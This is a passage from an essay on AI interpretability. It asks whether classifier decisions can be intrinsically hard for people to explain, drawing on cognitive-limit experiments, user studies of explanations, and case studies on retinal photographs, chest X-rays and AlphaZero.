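A tree needs so many leaves because every path has to test all twenty bits. If branches can rejoin, the diagram only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A weighted total fails because changing a given bit from 0 to 1 always moves the score in the same direction, but the correct answer changes sometimes to 1 and sometimes to 0, depending on the other bits.

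These lengths don't contradict the invariance theorem, which covers only general-purpose languages. A decision tree can't count or repeat a step, so no translator of fixed length can turn every short program into a short tree.

The English sentence is short partly because readers already know what an odd number is. Other familiar concepts can shorten explanations in the same way. If a lender and its customers had a word for applicants whose short time in a job is harmless, one condition might replace many of the second lender's. The word's definition would count towards the explanation's length for anyone who didn't know it, as with the concepts that analysts find inside a network.

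A claim that a decision is intrinsically hard to explain should therefore specify the form of explanation, the features it may use and how much error it may make. The second lender might show that no decision tree with fewer than 100 leaves agrees with its classifier on 99% of past applicants. An exhaustive search could in principle prove this, but only for trees built from the features it considered.

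## How much of an explanation can a person follow?

Suppose the second lender did prove that no decision tree with fewer than 100 leaves matches its classifier closely enough. Its decisions would be intrinsically hard to explain only if 100 leaves are too many for people to follow, which has to be tested by experiment. How many leaves are too many also depends on what the person has to do. An applicant needs only the path that applies to her, which has about seven conditions if the tree is well balanced. A loan officer who wants to anticipate the classifier's decisions has to know much more of the tree.

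### What Miller measured

Papers on explanation often take their limit on the size of an explanation from the psychologist George Miller. Subercaseaux and colleagues, for instance, cite him for the claim that an explanation with more than nine features is probably too large. But *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) is about two simpler abilities than following an explanation. The first is absolute judgment, such as hearing a single tone and saying which of a known set it is. Listeners managed about 2.5 bits per judgment, so they could reliably tell about six tones apart. The second is immediate memory. A person can repeat about seven digits or other items straight after hearing them.

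Neither task resembles reading an explanation, because a reader can go back and check an explanation. Miller suspected that the match between the two sevens was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015) notes that rather little research on the numerical limit followed Miller's paper for about 40 years. His *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) estimates that the central memory store of young adults holds three to five meaningful items.

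What counts as an item depends on what the person knows. Miller showed that people get round the limit by recoding several items as one unit, or *chunk*. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Thirty features that all reflect income can likewise be one item to a loan officer, so a fixed maximum number of features makes little sense.

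### Learning a rule from examples

Length does matter when people have to work out a rule for themselves. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman tested 215 people on 41 types of category. The participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. One screen showed all the members and non-members of an invented species for 10 to 20 seconds. The participants then classified all the amoebas one at a time.

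Feldman measured each rule by its shortest formula in "and", "or" and "not", counting every mention of a feature. Here are four of the rules, each of which covers four of the eight possible amoebas:

| Members of the species | Length according to Feldman |
|---|---|
| The nucleus is large | 1 |
| The nucleus is both large and dark, or neither | 4 |
| At most one of three properties (large, dark, round) | 6 |
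| None or exactly two of the three properties | 10 |

People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. They also did better when non-members outnumbered members of the amoeba species. These two factors explained about half of the variance in the results, and Feldman acknowledges that other influences must account for the rest.

He also reports that formula length exactly predicts the order of difficulty that earlier researchers found for the six types of rule with three features and four members. That claim is doubtful, because his method of shortening formulas was approximate. He gives one of the six a length of 6, but "neither large nor round, or round and not dark" describes the same amoebas with a length of 4. The shorter length ties it with the second rule in the table, which people found easier. The general trend across 41 types doesn't depend on any single formula.

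*The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary on the experiment, leaves open how far the result extends beyond such simple categories. It may not extend to explanations, because Feldman never told his participants the rule. The last rule in the table, the parity of three features, is hard to discover in 20 seconds, but most people could presumably apply it once told it. The experiment is therefore more relevant to an analyst who tries to guess a classifier's rule from its decisions than to an applicant who reads the reason for a decision.

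### How many variables at once?

Even people who have all the information in front of them can fail if they must consider too many variables together. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics graphs of invented data and asked them to complete sentences describing what the graphs showed. A graph with two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With a third variable, the difference between carrot and chocolate cake might be larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, and so on.

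Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance, although they all had experience with this kind of data. To check that the amount of information wasn't causing the drop, the researchers compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, which take the same number of bars to draw. Participants said things like "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account. The University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone reading a complicated explanation could do the same without noticing.

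This limit applies to interactions, not to the total number of features. An additive scorecard with 11 features is well within it, because a reader can deal with one row at a time. The second lender's rule about short employment already involves four variables: time in the job, age, trade and size of loan. Few people could picture how all four interact across every applicant, and the lender has hundreds of such rules. But a loan officer can follow one decision by checking the applicant's four values in turn.

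The researchers designed their problems so that people couldn't break them into steps like this. The limit of four therefore applies to what people can consider at once, and a good explanation may help them stay below it.

### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can follow written rules. Participants read lists of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check one that the researchers supplied, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether the supplied recommendation was correct.

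The researchers varied the rules in several ways and estimated how much time each change added to a correct answer:

| Addition to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One new concept, such as a combination of conditions used in several rules | About 6 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in each rule's recommendation | About 2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

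Going from one new concept to five slowed participants more than going from two lines to ten. Participants also took longer when the concepts had names than when the conditions were written out in full each time, by about 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. A new word can shorten an explanation, but it probably saves time only after a person has used it often, as loan officers have with "income". The participants had no chance to get used to a concept before they had to learn others, because each question was about a different alien.

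None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty showed up as extra time instead. The results therefore measure effort and don't show where people would start to fail. The longest list had only ten lines. The researchers also excluded recruits who failed the practice questions or took very long over an answer, which left 367 of the original 900. Some of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but others may have been unable to follow even the practice rules.

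### A clear model can hide its mistakes

People can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each new apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

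Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even worse than people who saw none, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The eight-feature model has no interactions, and anyone with a calculator could have worked out its predictions. But participants got a flat fee of $2.50, so they had little reason to do the calculation.

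The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction in either experiment.

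Information overload seems to be the cause. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap nearly disappeared. People could evidently spot the problem when something drew their attention to it, so a lender that gives its staff a readable scorecard should also flag unusual applicants.

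### Recent tests of explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people can predict a classifier's decisions from the kind of explanation that attribution methods produce. They showed 200 participants line graphs, each with a highlighted section that supposedly determined whether a simulated classifier chose class A or class B. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the classifier's decision each time, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. The researchers had designed the classifier's decisions themselves, so they knew which section determined them and could vary how much of it they highlighted.

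People predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. The highlighting showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what distinguished the two classes. Attributions in general have this weakness, since they score features but don't include the rule that separates the classes.

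Some participants predicted the classifier's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. They may have found another pattern that usually gave the same answer, or learned to recognise the right one without being able to describe it. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

Explanations in ordinary language can state a reason outright. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations that language models wrote for their own yes-or-no answers. A participant might see the model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and have to predict its answer for a sports car. Participants predicted more accurately when they could read the explanations. The human part of the study used 50 questions, each with seven variations, and explanations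 by GPT-4, now an old model.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model reached its answers. If an explanation mentions how fast a cheetah runs, a reader can use that fact to predict the model's next answer, whether or not the model used it. When Hong and Roth had other language models make the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by only about 15, because the stronger model could already predict many answers without them.

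Researchers like to use language models as stand-ins for people because studies with people are slow and expensive. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation and predict the right answer from its own knowledge. Its success then doesn't show whether a loan applicant could have used the explanation.

### Too hard or too tedious?

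These experiments do not separate several reasons people fail to follow an explanation. Five interacting variables seem to exceed what people can consider at once, even people with relevant training. Applying eight weights and adding up the results only takes effort. Other explanations require training or vocabulary that most people lack but some have or could acquire. Few of us could follow the evidence for a new particle, yet we say that physics explains it, because specialists can follow the evidence and teach others to.

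Many decisions that nobody can explain may simply take more effort to understand than people are willing to make. For example, a classifier might set the launch price of a luxury sparkling water, or judge from a dental scan which of two bacteria caused an infection. A person could perhaps learn to understand such decisions in a few weeks or months, but hardly anyone wants to spend that long studying details such as the bottling and transport costs of sparkling water. If nobody does, the decisions remain as unexplained in practice as if they were beyond human ability.

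No problem is boring in itself, because somebody may have a good reason to study it. Work on the dental scans, for example, might help dentists detect gum disease earlier. A hospital can pay a specialist to learn a tedious rule, but no salary will let her hold ten interacting variables in mind. A decision that is merely tedious to explain is therefore not intrinsically hard to explain in the sense used here. Anyone who says that an explanation is too complex for people should specify which people, and how much time they would have to learn it.

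### Testing an explanation on new cases

The most direct way to find out whether people can follow an explanation is to ask them to predict decisions they haven't seen. A lender could give a group of loan officers the explanation and 20 new applications, and ask them what the classifier decided. A second group would get the same applications and a few past decisions but no explanation. The difference in accuracy between the groups shows how much the explanation helps.

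Several details can spoil the result:

- Half of the 20 cases should be approvals. If the classifier approves 80% of applicants, an officer who always answers "approve" would otherwise get 80% right.
- The explanation has to be a general rule or a set of reasons for *earlier* decisions. A reason such as "income too low" for the new applicant would give the answer away.
- Some cases should differ from an earlier one in a single feature that reverses the decision, because people may otherwise succeed by repeating the earlier answer.
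- Some should be unusual, to reveal whether people notice where the classifier goes wrong.

A person who guesses on 20 balanced cases has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so the lender should look at the whole group before it concludes much from one good score. It should also ask the officers to describe the rule, since some of Baer's participants predicted well but described the rule wrongly. A variation described in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) may be more useful for applicants. In it, a person changes one feature to get a different decision, which is what a refused applicant usually wants to know how to do.

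The lender can then let both groups practise with feedback for a few days and test them on fresh cases. If only the group with the explanation improves, the obstacle was probably a lack of training or unfamiliar vocabulary, and people can learn to follow the decisions with practice. If both groups improve equally, they are learning from the feedback, and the explanation adds little. If neither improves, people can't use this explanation, but they might do better with another. For example, someone given the parity of twenty bits as a list of 524,288 rules would probably fail even after weeks of practice, but could pass once told to count the 1s.

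## What happened when researchers tried to explain decisions that puzzled experts?

In a test of that kind, the lender already has an explanation and wants to know whether people can use it. Researchers have also studied systems that did something experts couldn't do or explain, and in those cases the researchers had to find the explanation first. The best-known cases involve retinal photographs, X-rays and chess.

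### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, such as blood pressure and smoking, from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The networks could also predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that they could pick out the man's photograph in 97% of random pairs of one man and one woman.

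The result appeared in a journal in 2018 and surprised many eye doctors. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 letter to a journal, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and Liu then trained a classifier with software that requires no programming and got an AUC of 0.93. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the classifier was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere.

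Ophthalmologists don't learn to tell a patient's sex from the retina, and they can't do it without training. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and asked them to pick the male. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another 31 people, who had never worked with such photographs, scored 52.0%.

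The first attempts to explain the classifiers used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a decision. Poplin's maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Korot and colleagues found signs that the fovea, the spot with the sharpest vision, also mattered, as their classifier was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. These results suggest where the information is, but they don't show what differs there between men and women.

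Another team measured features that eye doctors already knew about, such as the shape of the disc and the paths of the vessels. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a weighted sum of these features predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78, well above chance but far below 0.97. Female eyes had more green and blue in the photograph and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues object that the team tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

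### From heat maps to testable differences

Delavari's team used a classifier only as a source of ideas. They excluded diseased eyes and trained a network on 3,306 photographs, compared with Poplin's 1.8 million. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. They then looked at heat maps and at photographs altered to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and had a sharper optic disc.

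From these pictures, the researchers wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that male eyes have more vessel branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and retested the nine that held up on another 400. Five survived. The effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation:

| Difference in male eyes | Effect size, first test | Effect size, second test |
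|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The effects shrank because a small first test tends to select differences that chance has exaggerated. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported large differences that were mostly due to chance. The largest remaining effect is small. If the measurements are normally distributed, someone who used only the number of nodes would pick the right eye in about 58% of pairs. The hypotheses about the disc's size, brightness and sharpness all failed either the first or the second test.

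Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown each time. On 100 further pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the non-experts 66.2%, so experience with retinas evidently gave the ophthalmologists no advantage.

### Did people learn the network's reasons?

An AUC also measures success on random pairs, so we can compare these scores with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues say the similarity is consistent with people having adopted everything the researchers had learned from the network. But people could reach a similar score with different cues. With effects of this size, someone who combined the five differences perfectly would be right about 65% of the time if the differences were independent. Three of the five are closely related measures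 of the vessel network, so the true figure is probably nearer 62%. The participants may have picked up other cues during the practice, or the differences may have been larger in the photographs they saw. Nobody practised without the presentation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

The statistical tests also measured only the retinas. They show that male eyes have slightly more vessel branches on average, but this does not establish that the network uses the number of branches to decide. To test that, a researcher could add branches to a photograph, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the network's answer shifts towards "male".

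The evidence supports calling part of the problem inexplicable. A few differences that fit on an index card took people from guessing to roughly the level of the small network. But Poplin's AUC of 0.97 is still far above what people or hand-measured features have achieved in these studies.

The remaining signal may consist of many more weak cues. An AUC of 0.97 would require about 110 independent differences, each with an effect size of 0.25. Each could be simple, but few people could keep track of so many, so the large network's decisions would be intrinsically hard to explain. Alternatively, researchers may have missed a strong cue. Delavari and colleagues recount that this happened with judging the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to take years of experience. After a researcher identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to people with no experience, they soon matched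 the professionals.

To decide between the two, researchers could fit small models to named measurements from the very large datasets, adding one measurement at a time. If ten measurements gave an AUC of 0.95, most decisions would have a short explanation. If the AUC were still rising slowly after 100, the case for intrinsic difficulty would be much stronger, though a better measurement could still overturn it.

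*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a 2025 study, extended the method to disease. It trained classifiers to tell the sex of patients with an eye disease caused by diabetes, to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women. It used 2,967 photographs, according to Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, so that the classifier couldn't use these as substitutes for sex. It did at least as well as earlier classifiers trained on small datasets of healthy eyes. The study suggests that the disease may add sex differences of its own, but the classifier's performance alone doesn't show what they are.

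### A patient's race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for each group, and it was between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested each network on X-rays from a different collection. Networks scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one, which makes these results more puzzling.

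Gichoya and colleagues report a widespread tacit belief among radiologists that nobody can do this by eye, but they give no test scores for radiologists. The evidence that experts can't do it is therefore weaker than in the retina case. It's also unknown how much radiologists would improve with training.

The researchers first looked for an ordinary characteristic that could stand in for race. Some of their tests used only patients' records, and others used X-rays with one possible explanation reduced or removed:

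| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-rays in which doctors found no disease | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed to hide bone density | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Network trained on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

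Most of these results are evidence against the networks using a simple substitute for race. The patients' records together predicted race with a score of only 0.65, and the networks still recognised race in patients with no visible disease. But the records are crude: body mass index, for example, reduces a person's build to one number, while a network can use the distribution of fat and muscle. The 0.65 therefore doesn't measure how much a network could learn about the same characteristics from the image.

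The last row is harder to interpret. The fall to 0.75 is much larger than those in the other image tests, which could mean that disease matters more than it appeared to in those tests. The fall could also have another cause, such as a smaller training set after the researchers balanced the diseases.

### Filters, crops and noise

The researchers then damaged the images to find out where the information was. The figures for patches come from a 2021 preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race*:

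| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| One of nine equal patches blacked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of the nine patches kept | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Random noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by the heat map covered | at least 0.67 |

Even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. The researchers also filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low-pass filters, which keep broad shapes and remove fine texture, sharply reduced performance only when the images were badly blurred. Performance stayed high with high-pass filters, which keep fine texture and remove broad shapes, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

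For the filters and patches, the researchers trained new networks on the altered images, so the results show whether a network can still find the information. For noise, blur and covered areas, the preprint describes altering only the test images. A network that has never seen a blurred X-ray may fail on one that still contains the information, so an AUC of 0.64 doesn't show that blurring removed it. The result for covered areas is also uncertain, because the preprint gave at least 0.86 and the published paper gives at least 0.67.

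### Does the surviving signal show redundancy?

The patch results closely resemble the duplicated income figures. A network given only the top middle patch had an AUC of 0.88, and one given only the rest of the image had an AUC of 0.90, so each part was nearly enough by itself. By the equations for redundancy and synergy, a patch that is informative by itself but adds little to the others must carry mostly redundant information. AUC is only a rough substitute for information, but the pattern is clear.

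The filter results also imply that the information about race must be present at least twice in the images, in broad shapes and in fine texture. Networks could recognise race after either a medium-width low-pass filter or a wide high-pass filter, even though the first keeps only frequencies that the second removes.

This redundancy explains why the heat maps and masks were uninformative. Covering any one area has little effect if the other areas carry the same information. But a signal isn't necessarily simple just because it is repeated across the X-ray. It could be a slight difference in overall contrast, which would take one sentence to describe, or an intricate texture that nobody could put into words.

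So the X-ray decisions are inexplicable in the sense that redundancy hides the reason, but we don't yet know whether a short reason exists. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any one image feature responsible for the result, but they don't rule out a combination.

### Bodies, diseases or machines?

The main alternative explanation is that the networks recognise a mixture of ordinary characteristics that happen to differ between the groups in a given hospital. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound videos, supports this. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that are known to differ between racial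 groups in large populations.

The ultrasound result makes a mixture of ordinary causes more plausible. It doesn't refute the X-ray result, which carried over between hospitals, because ultrasound and X-rays produce very different images. A smaller X-ray study by Jabbour and colleagues also found a much weaker signal, with an AUC of 0.66 on images from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way Jabbour's team reused networks trained on other datasets may have lowered the score.

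The signal might also come from how hospitals take the images. Different machines, exposure settings or ways of positioning patients could all leave traces, and if patients of different races tend to go to different clinics, a network could predict race from signs of the clinic. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by training networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and the networks could still predict race. When they used photographs of X-rays instead of the original digital files, performance fell but was still better than chance. Differences between hospitals or machines are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but these tests don't rule out differences in how staff position patients or set the exposure on the same machine.

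An experiment on raw data could separate the causes. X-ray machines process what the detector records before producing an image, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that future work could isolate signals before this stage. Researchers could process the same patient's raw data in several ways and check whether the network's answer changes. If it did, the processing would be at least part of the reason. If it didn't, they could measure body composition directly and test whether a small model based on those measurements recognises race as well as the network does. If the small model did as well, that would show that a short explanation exists.

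In the study's preprint, the researchers also tested a network trained to detect disease. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network's activations contain information about race, but not that the network uses this information to detect disease. The published paper goes further and says that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. That may be true, and earlier research had found such differences, but none of these tests shows that recognising race caused them.

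### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, and became stronger than any human player. It chooses a legal move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It isn't a classifier, and a good move is harder to define than a correct class label. Still, its choices raise the same question, because experts can often see that a move works without knowing why the program chose it.

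Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already have. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations. It has four steps:

1. Take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers in a position and a worse alternative, and record the network's activations along both.
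2. Find a direction, with as few nonzero components as possible, on which the preferred line scores higher than the alternative.
3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and check whether it then chooses AlphaZero's moves in new positions with the same concept.
4. Test whether the concept is new, by checking that the direction fits the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games.

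The third step replaces human judgment with an experiment. If a weaker network can't learn anything useful from the examples, there is little reason to spend a grandmaster's time on them.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's play.

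| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the study used few players and few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player solved only one more puzzle the second time. If each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by luck in about one in 16 studies. The attempt to teach one of the concepts also failed.

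Schut and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero. But the players may have improved without learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles differed from the first and may have been easier. The players may also have got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose, and then looked for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that could rule out these explanations.

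In a better test, half the players would solve the first set of puzzles before the training and the second set after it, and the other half would do the reverse. A control group would study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles unrelated to the concepts. If the players who studied the concepts improved more than the control group, they must have learned something specific to those concepts.

If the improvement is real, people can learn these concepts, and the moves that depend on them are probably inexplicable, not intrinsically hard to explain. But the method can't show what share of AlphaZero's decisions are of this kind, because its third step discards every concept that a weaker network failed to learn, and the intrinsically hard ones may be among those. The grandmasters are also among the best players in the world, so an ordinary club player may not be able to learn an idea that they can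 pick up from a few examples.

The researchers published a journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, April 2025). The experiment taught the concepts by example, so it doesn't show whether anyone can put them into words. A player may find the right move in a new position without being able to say what it has in common with the earlier ones, as happened to some people in the experiment with highlighted line graphs. To find out whether a short explanation exists, the researchers could ask each grandmaster to describe the idea in a few sentences, then give only those sentences to players who had never seen the puzzles.
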